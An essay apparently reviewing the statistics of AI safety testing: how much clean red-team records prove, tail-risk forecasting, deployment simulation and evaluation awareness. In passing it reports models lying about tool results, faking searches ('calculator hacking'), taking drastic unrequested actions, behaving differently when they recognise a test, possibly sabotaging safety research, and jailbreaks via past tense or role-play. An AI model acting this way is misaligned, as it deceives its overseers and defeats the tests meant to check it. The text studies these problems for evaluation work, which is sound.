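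A single failure seldom settles whether an AI system is good enough. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains that programmers can trace an error in ordinary software to a line of code and correct it, but cannot do this with a neural network that learned from examples. Testers therefore have to estimate how often it goes wrong, and the estimate depends on which cases they choose. In Wiesbrock's example, a system recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one with the opposite mixture measures 86. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the correct figure is 90.7. For now, suppose that the testers have avoided this problem by using a random sample of prompts from real use.

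### 520 prompts without a failure

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a system passes all of them, its failure rate is below 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174, with 95 per cent confidence, using the exact formula behind the rule of three. But a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a chance of $0.999^{520}$, or 59 per cent, of also passing all 520. At a million uses a day, that system would fail about a thousand times a day.

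Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record should change someone's mind. ("Red-team" testers try to make a system misbehave.) Suppose the failure rate is either $p_1$, which is too high, or $p_0$, which is acceptable. A clean record of $n$ prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

This is the same kind of factor as in the swan calculation. For 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, it is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 44 per cent. If the rates were 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the same clean record would lower that probability to about 7 per cent.

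Solving for $n$ gives the number of prompts needed for any chosen change in the odds. In the table, the acceptable rate is always half the higher one. The last column gives the number of prompts at which a system with the higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

| Higher failure rate | To halve its odds | To cut its odds to a tenth | To cut its odds to a hundredth | To keep the chance of passing below 5% |
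|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

Testing for failures that are ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. Kaur concludes that collections the size of AdvBench are large enough for failures that happen about once in 100 uses, but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If nobody can test more than 100,000 prompts, a clean record cannot halve the odds of any given failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur thinks developers should then stop asking for bigger collections and look for other kinds of evidence.

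How far the odds of the higher failure rate need to fall depends on the stakes. Suppose the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and they start out equally likely. If releasing an unsafe system would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds of the higher rate must fall to 1 to 100, which takes 9,204 prompts without a failure.

Comparing two systems is harder than testing one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one system fails in 1 per cent of uses and another in 0.5 per cent, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each. Using AdvBench's prompts would give them about a 23 per cent chance.

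Kaur assumes the failure rates in these calculations, because few developers publish measured ones. Kaur sets $p_0$ at half of $p_1$ because safety reports often claim to have halved some kind of failure, but two rates so close together are hard to tell apart. If the alternative to failing once in 1,000 uses is never failing at all, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds by 0.59 instead of 0.77, and testers need about half as many prompts for the same change.

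### One failure compared with a clean record

It is tempting to think that one bad answer always outweighs hundreds of good ones. Kaur shows that this depends on which failure rates are in question. Exactly one failure in $n$ prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If an AI system's failure rate is either 0.001 or 0.0005, exactly one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. A clean record divides those odds by 1.30, so the single failure is stronger evidence. The difference is much greater for rarer failures. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, one failure almost doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean record lowers them by only about a quarter of 1 per cent.

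When the acceptable rate is half the higher rate, $p_1$, a clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence if $p_1$ is about $\ln 2/n$. For 520 prompts, that is 1.33 failures per 1,000 uses, and at higher values of $p_1$ the clean record is stronger. Above about 2.7 per 1,000, even a single failure counts in the system's favour, because the higher rate would usually have produced more. A system that fails in 1 per cent of uses should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure divides the odds of that rate by nearly seven.

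These calculations concern how often a system fails. A single failure that testers can reproduce is nearly conclusive evidence that the system can do the unwanted thing at all.

### What counts as one trial

The formulas treat $n$ as the number of independent trials, which testers can easily overstate, for example by asking the same question repeatedly and counting every answer. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Kaur discusses a 2023 report by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude 2, which gave five answers to each of 328 prompts. Anthropic reported that four of the prompts had led to a harmful answer, but not how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, the total could have been anywhere from 4 to 20. Users would want to know that total because they receive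 individual answers. But the 1,640 answers are not independent trials, because the harmful ones were concentrated in a few prompts. For one of the four prompts, about half of the answers went wrong.

Failures can also cluster in particular kinds of prompt. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small language models school arithmetic problems, changing the names and numbers each time. In one problem, 82 per cent of a model's failures came when one fraction in it was 2/7. In two other problems, with different models, a single value accounted for 86 and 81 per cent of the failures. The models often repeated the same mistake when asked again. Testing the 2/7 version a hundred times would therefore show little about the other versions, and even a hundred different versions would miss most of the failures if none of them used 2/7.

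Prompts that paraphrase one template are partly alike, like ravens from one nesting site. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, AdvBench's 520 prompts would give about as much information as 153 independent ones, as the 520 ravens did. Kaur warns against putting 153 into the formulas above and recommends a model in which each family has its own failure rate. In that model, a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would produce a clean record about 77 per cent of the time instead of 59 per cent, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.57 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a clean record, just as they could not estimate it from a sample of ravens that are all black.

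An adaptive tester, who chooses each prompt based on the last answer, might make a hundred attempts to get a harmful answer. Kaur counts all hundred attempts as one trial because they depend on one another. A second trial would require starting again with a different tester or a new random starting point.

One campaign can still be as informative as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a skilled tester would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe systems but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the tester fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. Achieving the same reduction with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 without a failure, if unsafe systems fail at a rate of 0.001 and acceptable ones at 0.0005. But if the tester would succeed against 90 per cent of both kinds, a failed campaign shows nothing about whether the system is unsafe. Developers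 can measure the tester's success rate against unsafe systems by using a system that they know can produce the harmful answer. Kaur says developers often build such systems but almost never report the result.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars pose the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the cars' rate was no higher would take 275 million miles without a death, or about twelve and a half years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars did kill people at that rate, measuring it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

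By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo's figures imply three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 or so expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Three crashes are too few to measure Waymo's rate precisely, but the top of the 95 per cent range is about 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.21. Crashes causing any injury were 82 per cent less frequent. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found a smaller difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

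These results are better evidence about serious crashes than about deaths. Waymo's comparison combines deaths and serious injuries, and human drivers at the 2016 rate would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would be barely enough to show that the cars kill less often.

The comparison with humans is also imperfect. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It does not correct for serious crashes that human drivers fail to report, which probably makes the humans look safer than they are. The cities have little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance.

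Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not establish safety before cars went on sale. Waymo's mileage does not contradict this, because the company accumulated most of it after its cars were already carrying passengers as taxis. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough, and later checks those decisions against the crash record.

### Failures too rare to appear in the tests

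Language models can answer far more prompts than a car can drive miles, but measuring rare failures by ordinary sampling still takes a very large number of answers. Kim and colleagues calculate that testers would need about ten million answers to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested unreleased OpenAI models on real ChatGPT conversations, and even they put their detection limit at about 3 cases in 100,000.

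One remedy is to sample more heavily where failures are common and then correct for the oversampling. Kim and colleagues first drew versions of each arithmetic problem at random, noted which names and numbers appeared in the failures, and drew those more often in the next round. If the final method picks a version ten times as often as a uniform draw would, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, this matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer answers. It also showed that, among models that all scored above 99.9 per cent, one failed 2.4 times as often as another. But the method needs some failures to work, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem that had produced too few.

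*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to estimate how often rare failures occur, which is to alter a model so that harmful answers are more likely, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original would have been to give it. With 500 answers, the method can estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the original gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt.

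Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for extreme behaviour in stages. They draw prompts at random, keep those that produce the worst answers, change them slightly to find more prompts with answers at least as bad, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after three rounds belong to the worst thousandth. Using as few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers. However, they generated the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of word fragments, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not apply to deployment.

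Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet happened from how close the model had come to them. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. The researchers can often calculate this chance for a particular harmful sentence from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. They do this for every test prompt, take the ten highest chances, and extend the trend to a larger number of prompts. If $p_{\max}$ is the highest chance expected among $n$ prompts, the method assumes that

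$$-\ln(-\ln p_{\max}) \approx c + d\ln n,$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants fitted to those ten prompts.

Suppose the highest chance is typically $10^{-6}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The highest chance would be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 among 100,000. Testers could therefore expect a serious weakness to appear in deployment even if the model refused every request in the test.

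Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Their forecasts of the highest chance were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, or 86 per cent when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. Some forecasts were much further out, and the average error over all the settings was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

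The forecasts depend on an assumption about the *tail*, the small share of prompts with the highest chances of failure. Statisticians have proved a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed the pattern called the Gumbel distribution. They supported this choice by pointing to the fairly straight lines in their results and by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. But the theorem does not give the number of prompts needed for the pattern to appear, and ten prompts are few for finding a trend. The researchers also assumed that the prompts in deployment would be of the same kind as those in the test, and they never forecast for more than a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

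This method could miss a failure with a sudden trigger, like the fraction 2/7. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that almost always makes a model fail, and without the phrase the model hardly ever comes close to failing. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 98 per cent chance of not including the phrase, and its results would then give no sign of the problem. In a million uses, the model would fail about twenty times.

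## Whether an AI system's tests resemble its real use

The calculations about clean records assumed that testers draw their prompts at random from real use, which they rarely do. Developers mostly test a new model on prompts written for the purpose, or on real prompts chosen for their difficulty. A clean record then shows how the model behaves on prompts of that kind. To conclude anything about deployment, testers also need a *linking assumption*, a premise about how the test prompts relate to the ones users will send.

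### From test prompts to real prompts

Without a linking assumption, a clean record sets no limit on the real failure rate. Kaur shows this with an extreme case, in which the prompts that cause failures are very rare in the test and very common in deployment. Suppose they make up one in 10,000 of the prompts that testers draw from, but half of those in deployment. A system that fails on all of them has a 95 per cent chance of passing a test of 520 prompts, and will then fail in half of its uses.

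Even a modest assumption gives some limit. Suppose that the test leaves out certain kinds of prompt altogether, and that these make up a share $u$ of real use. Suppose also that no other kind is more than $k$ times as common in real use as in the test. Each kind in the test then adds at most $k$ times as much to the real failure rate as to the test's, and at worst the system fails on everything the test left out, so

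$$\text{real failure rate} \le k\times\text{test failure rate}+u.$$

If $k$ is 5 and $u$ is 10 per cent, 520 prompts without a failure put an upper limit of about 12.9 per cent on the real failure rate. Ten times as many prompts without a failure would lower that limit only to 10.3 per cent. To lower it below 10 per cent, testers have to try the missing kinds of prompt or learn about them in another way.

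To measure how far public test sets are from ordinary use, Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. One method scored similarity by shared words, and the other used a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together. By both methods, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real prompts (0.057 and 0.055).

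These figures make it unsafe to assume that the tests cover ordinary use, but they do not show that the tests are bad, because designers of hard tests want them to differ from ordinary prompts. Deployed systems also face deliberate attacks, which a test set could resemble even if it is unlike everyday conversation. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether the tests resemble them, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing tests.

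### When a test should be harder than real use

A random sample of ordinary prompts is the wrong test for some purposes. An attacker who wants a recipe for nerve gas keeps trying prompts until one works, so developers need to know whether any prompt works, however unusual. If only one user in a million makes such a request, a random sample may not include one. Developers may also want to know how a model would behave in a situation that has not yet come up, such as being put in charge of research on its own successor.

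Engineers can test a bridge with lorries much heavier than its normal traffic, because a bridge that holds a heavy lorry will also hold a car. But prompts do not lie on a single scale like weight. Kaur points to published attacks that get past a model's refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role-play. A model that refuses a set of blunt requests, including one for instructions to make a weapon, may therefore still answer a polite question about how people used to make that weapon.

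A test can also be difficult without being informative. A failed attack is evidence of safety only if such attacks succeed more often against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. If a tester breaks 90 per cent of unsafe systems but also 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns reduce the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of less than eight.

Hard tests are a poor guide to how often a model fails in real use. OpenAI keeps sets of "challenging prompts", real prompts on which its earlier models misbehaved. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21 per cent of those about harassment and 6.7 per cent of those about sexual content. In real use, about 0.06 per cent of its answers contained disallowed harassment and 0.11 per cent disallowed sexual content. The test rate was about 330 times the real rate for harassment and about 60 times for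 sexual content, so no single correction would turn test results into real rates. Because the prompts were chosen for past failures, they are also better for checking whether old problems remain than for finding new ones.

### Regenerating answers to real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to estimate real rates more directly with a method they call deployment simulation. They take users' conversations with an existing model, pick one user message at random from each, and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next answer. Because the prompts come from real use, the method needs a much simpler linking assumption, namely that next month's users will ask roughly what last month's did and that the new model will behave in the simulation as it will after release.

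An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind already listed, another AI model grades the answers, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

They applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the others were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts apply best to conversations like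 those it included.

The simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among the categories that also had challenging prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any test prompt, so the test could not register a change.

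The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The table gives some examples for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of its tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
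| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the simulation's forecast, but simulation could still detect the behaviour. Calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of simulated answers would have revealed it before that model's release.

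Overall, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test for an improvement gave a p-value of 0.66. An earlier version of the analysis looked more favourable, partly because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 268. The simulation did better than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

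That division is of limited use to a developer, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates moved in the predicted direction and three moved the other way. The directional results were better because the researchers compared one simulation with another, which cancels any error that affects both equally.

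To find where the errors arose, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers to its own users' conversations. The model and the users were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from what serves real users, a problem they have since corrected.

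Tools are harder to simulate, because the result of a web search or a change to a file depends on things outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, another AI model made up the tools' responses. A judge that had to pick the real session from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

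The assumption about users can also fail. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models, although changes that OpenAI made to its instructions may explain part of this. A new feature may bring requests that no old conversation contains. Researchers outside OpenAI also cannot see its users' conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

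### How often models recognise a test

Test cases differ from real ones in being tests. This doesn't affect how a piece of bismuth or a kettle behaves, but it may make tests of an AI system an unrepresentative sample of its behaviour, just as European swans were an unrepresentative sample of swans. *Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Evidence that models have this ability is a positive reason to suspect that the sample is unrepresentative, and even Campbell and Franklin would not let an investigator ignore it.

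Williams and colleagues gave whole conversations to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was real or a test. In every group of conventional tests, it classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

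Other studies found weaker recognition. They usually report a score called AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured scores between 0.76 and 0.89 for 12 models on 413 tests and 333 real conversations. The newest model in each company's family scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 smaller models that anyone can download. Only 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

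Some of this ability is recognising a format. Nayan and colleagues also used a set of 5,733 prompts in which both tests and real requests could look like either an exam or a casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. One model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified nearly everything in exam format as a test. A model can still behave differently in tests without a sophisticated idea of testing. If it is more careful whenever it sees an exam question, its test results will be misleading, but rewriting the tests as ordinary messages might be enough to solve the problem.

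The measurements are sensitive to a study's design. Li and colleagues found that real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 looked more genuine to every judge than those with other models, so a study's results depend on which models' conversations it includes. They also depend on how the question is worded, and a wording that works well for one model can work badly for another. Most importantly, these studies ask the model to look for a test, which may lead it to detect things it would otherwise have missed. Researchers therefore also count how often tests are mentioned in models' output when no one has asked about them.

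GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of OpenAI's tests for dishonest or uncooperative behaviour, but in only 0.018 per cent of real conversations. In simulated deployments, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. Such counts can miss models that recognise a test but don't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 per cent. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6.

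Researchers have tried to detect from a model's internal activity when it recognises a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that internal activity differed between test and real prompts in all six models they examined, although at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal on a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to discuss tests in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

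A model may recognise a test from its setting or from its task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined the two separately in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested four models from 2025. They adapted Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the users and computer systems that the tested model deals with, to imitate a real coding assistant, and gave it ordinary jobs from the institute's own work. When models had to say which of two sessions was the test, most did worse than chance and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But the models could still recognise a test when the task was AI safety research that they had a chance to sabotage, and their explanations often mentioned how sensitive the situation was.

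If a task makes a model suspicious in a test but would make it just as suspicious in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide. Suspicion caused by an unconvincing test setting has no counterpart in real use. But Souly and colleagues point out that models are probably not yet doing many of the high-stakes tasks in real use, so nobody can compare the two directly.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

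A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it, and only acting on it makes test results misleading. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

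The clearest effects come from experiments in which researchers tell a model outright that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. They put a short note before each request and compared the refusal rate with the rate when the note did not mention monitoring.

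| What the note said | Change in refusals of harmful requests | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| This is a scored safety test | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |
| The same, written as a computer setting | +9.0 points | +3.0 points |
| A safety team reviews the answers | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| The company logs the answers to improve its service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |

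Refusals of harmful requests rose in every model and every language. The gap between the last two notes suggests that the prospect of a safety review matters more than being recorded. But a model may treat the words "safety test" as an instruction to be careful. If so, the results would not show that it becomes more careful when it works out for itself that it is in a test.

Nayan and colleagues' results support this doubt. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with various introductions. On average, models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when the introduction said that someone would grade the answer, and 12.2 per cent when it said that the situation was real. If models simply behaved better in tests, telling them that a situation was real should not have made them safer. For individual models, only 21 of 140 comparisons showed a difference that could be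 clearly distinguished from chance.

In another of their experiments, one model saw 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the situation was real or hypothetical. It refused outright 16.5 per cent of the time when the situation was real and 10.7 per cent when it was hypothetical. It complied about equally often in both cases, and ambiguous answers made up most of the difference. Nayan and colleagues also compared several measures of recognition, behaviour and internal activity across models. Of the 15 correlations, only the one between recognising tests and how models responded to such introductions was significant, and it was strong.

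*SayDo* (2026) looked at what models that control robots do when they suspect a test without being told about one. The models seemed to suspect a test in 19 per cent of dangerous tasks that called for a single answer, and in 6 per cent of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it was suspicious and 39 per cent of the others. This does not show that suspicion made it safer, because a more obviously dangerous task might cause both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, a model guessed that it was in a test and considered refusing, but decided that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it.

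Several studies find little or no effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Amelie Knecht, Lucas Florin and Thilo Hagendorff, who added or removed statements about being tested in models' reasoning and found at most small changes in the answers. Garg and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 25 models by Abhay Sheshadri and others, in which only five showed a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent. But Donnelly and colleagues also report that when researchers changed a model's internal representation of being tested, its safety behaviour changed too. The size and direction of the change varied between models.

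The evidence therefore supports a more limited worry than the recognition figures alone would justify. Models can often tell tests from real use, and some behave differently when told about a test, but researchers have not shown that most models routinely behave better because they have noticed one. The studies that found little effect do not rule out an effect in other models or on other kinds of behaviour. Many of them also used fairly small models, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that recognition is improving.

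### What could settle the matter

Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of its tests as tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 5 per cent of all other cases. It will misbehave in only about one test in 2,000, so it has a 77 per cent chance of passing 520 tests. If it recognised only half of the tests, that chance would be about 2 in a million. If it recognised every test, no number of them would reveal the problem. A recognised test has the same result whether the model is safe everywhere or only when it notices a test, so adding more of them is like counting more European swans to find out whether all swans are white.

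Making tests harder to recognise is therefore more useful than adding more of them. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Petri draft several versions of each step in a test. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and picked the one that looked most like real use. The researchers then showed the model a test and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the test 26 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. The figure rose from 2 to 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1 to 6 per cent for GPT-5.5. A model that could not tell the two apart would pick the test half the time, so most of these tests remain easy to recognise when the model is asked to compare them with real use.

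The realistic tests also produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Concerning behaviour became more common in three of the four models and less common in GPT-5.5. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps without being asked, such as writing to a regulator, after it found evidence of wrongdoing and could not reach anyone responsible. The realistic tests never combined those circumstances. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the original tests stated them bluntly, but in the realistic tests it often went along with harm hidden in routine work. The different situations could explain these changes even if neither model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it was being tested.

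The more realistic tests strayed further from the behaviour that the testers wanted to examine, and using the same computing power for more attempts uncovered more misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend more attempts for finding as many problems as possible in current models, which they say rarely seem to game their tests, and more realistic tests for anyone worried that a model might game them. Their method also relies on the tested model to judge realism honestly, but Li and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

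Deployment simulation avoids some of these difficulties because its prompts come from real users. It covers ordinary use best and provides little evidence about situations that users have not yet created. Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios are better suited to testing those situations. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, since every flagged case that a person reviewed was a false alarm. But they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it, and models could recognise their scenarios as tests.

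The most direct way to check a linking assumption is to record a forecast before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. If the real rate matches the forecast, the test was a good guide on that occasion, whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested. The comparison comes too late to prevent the first failures, and it cannot check a forecast about a catastrophe that has not happened. But for common problems, developers can use it to judge how far to trust the same method next time.

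An AI system's failures in testing and in real use can be compared only if they are measured in the same way. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against comparing systems by records collected for another purpose. California required companies testing driverless cars to report how often the automated driving disengaged, but the companies used different roads and conditions, so a lower figure did not mean a safer car. Similarly, complaints about an AI model will rise if more people use it, even if the model has not become worse. Investigators need the same definition of a failure before and after release, a count of the uses in which one could have occurred, and the same chance of noticing it.

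Williams and colleagues met most of these conditions by running the same graders on simulated and real answers. The graders are still a weak point because, for deceptive behaviour, they often depend on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. If a future model stopped doing so, the graders could miss the deception both before and after release, and the forecast would appear correct.
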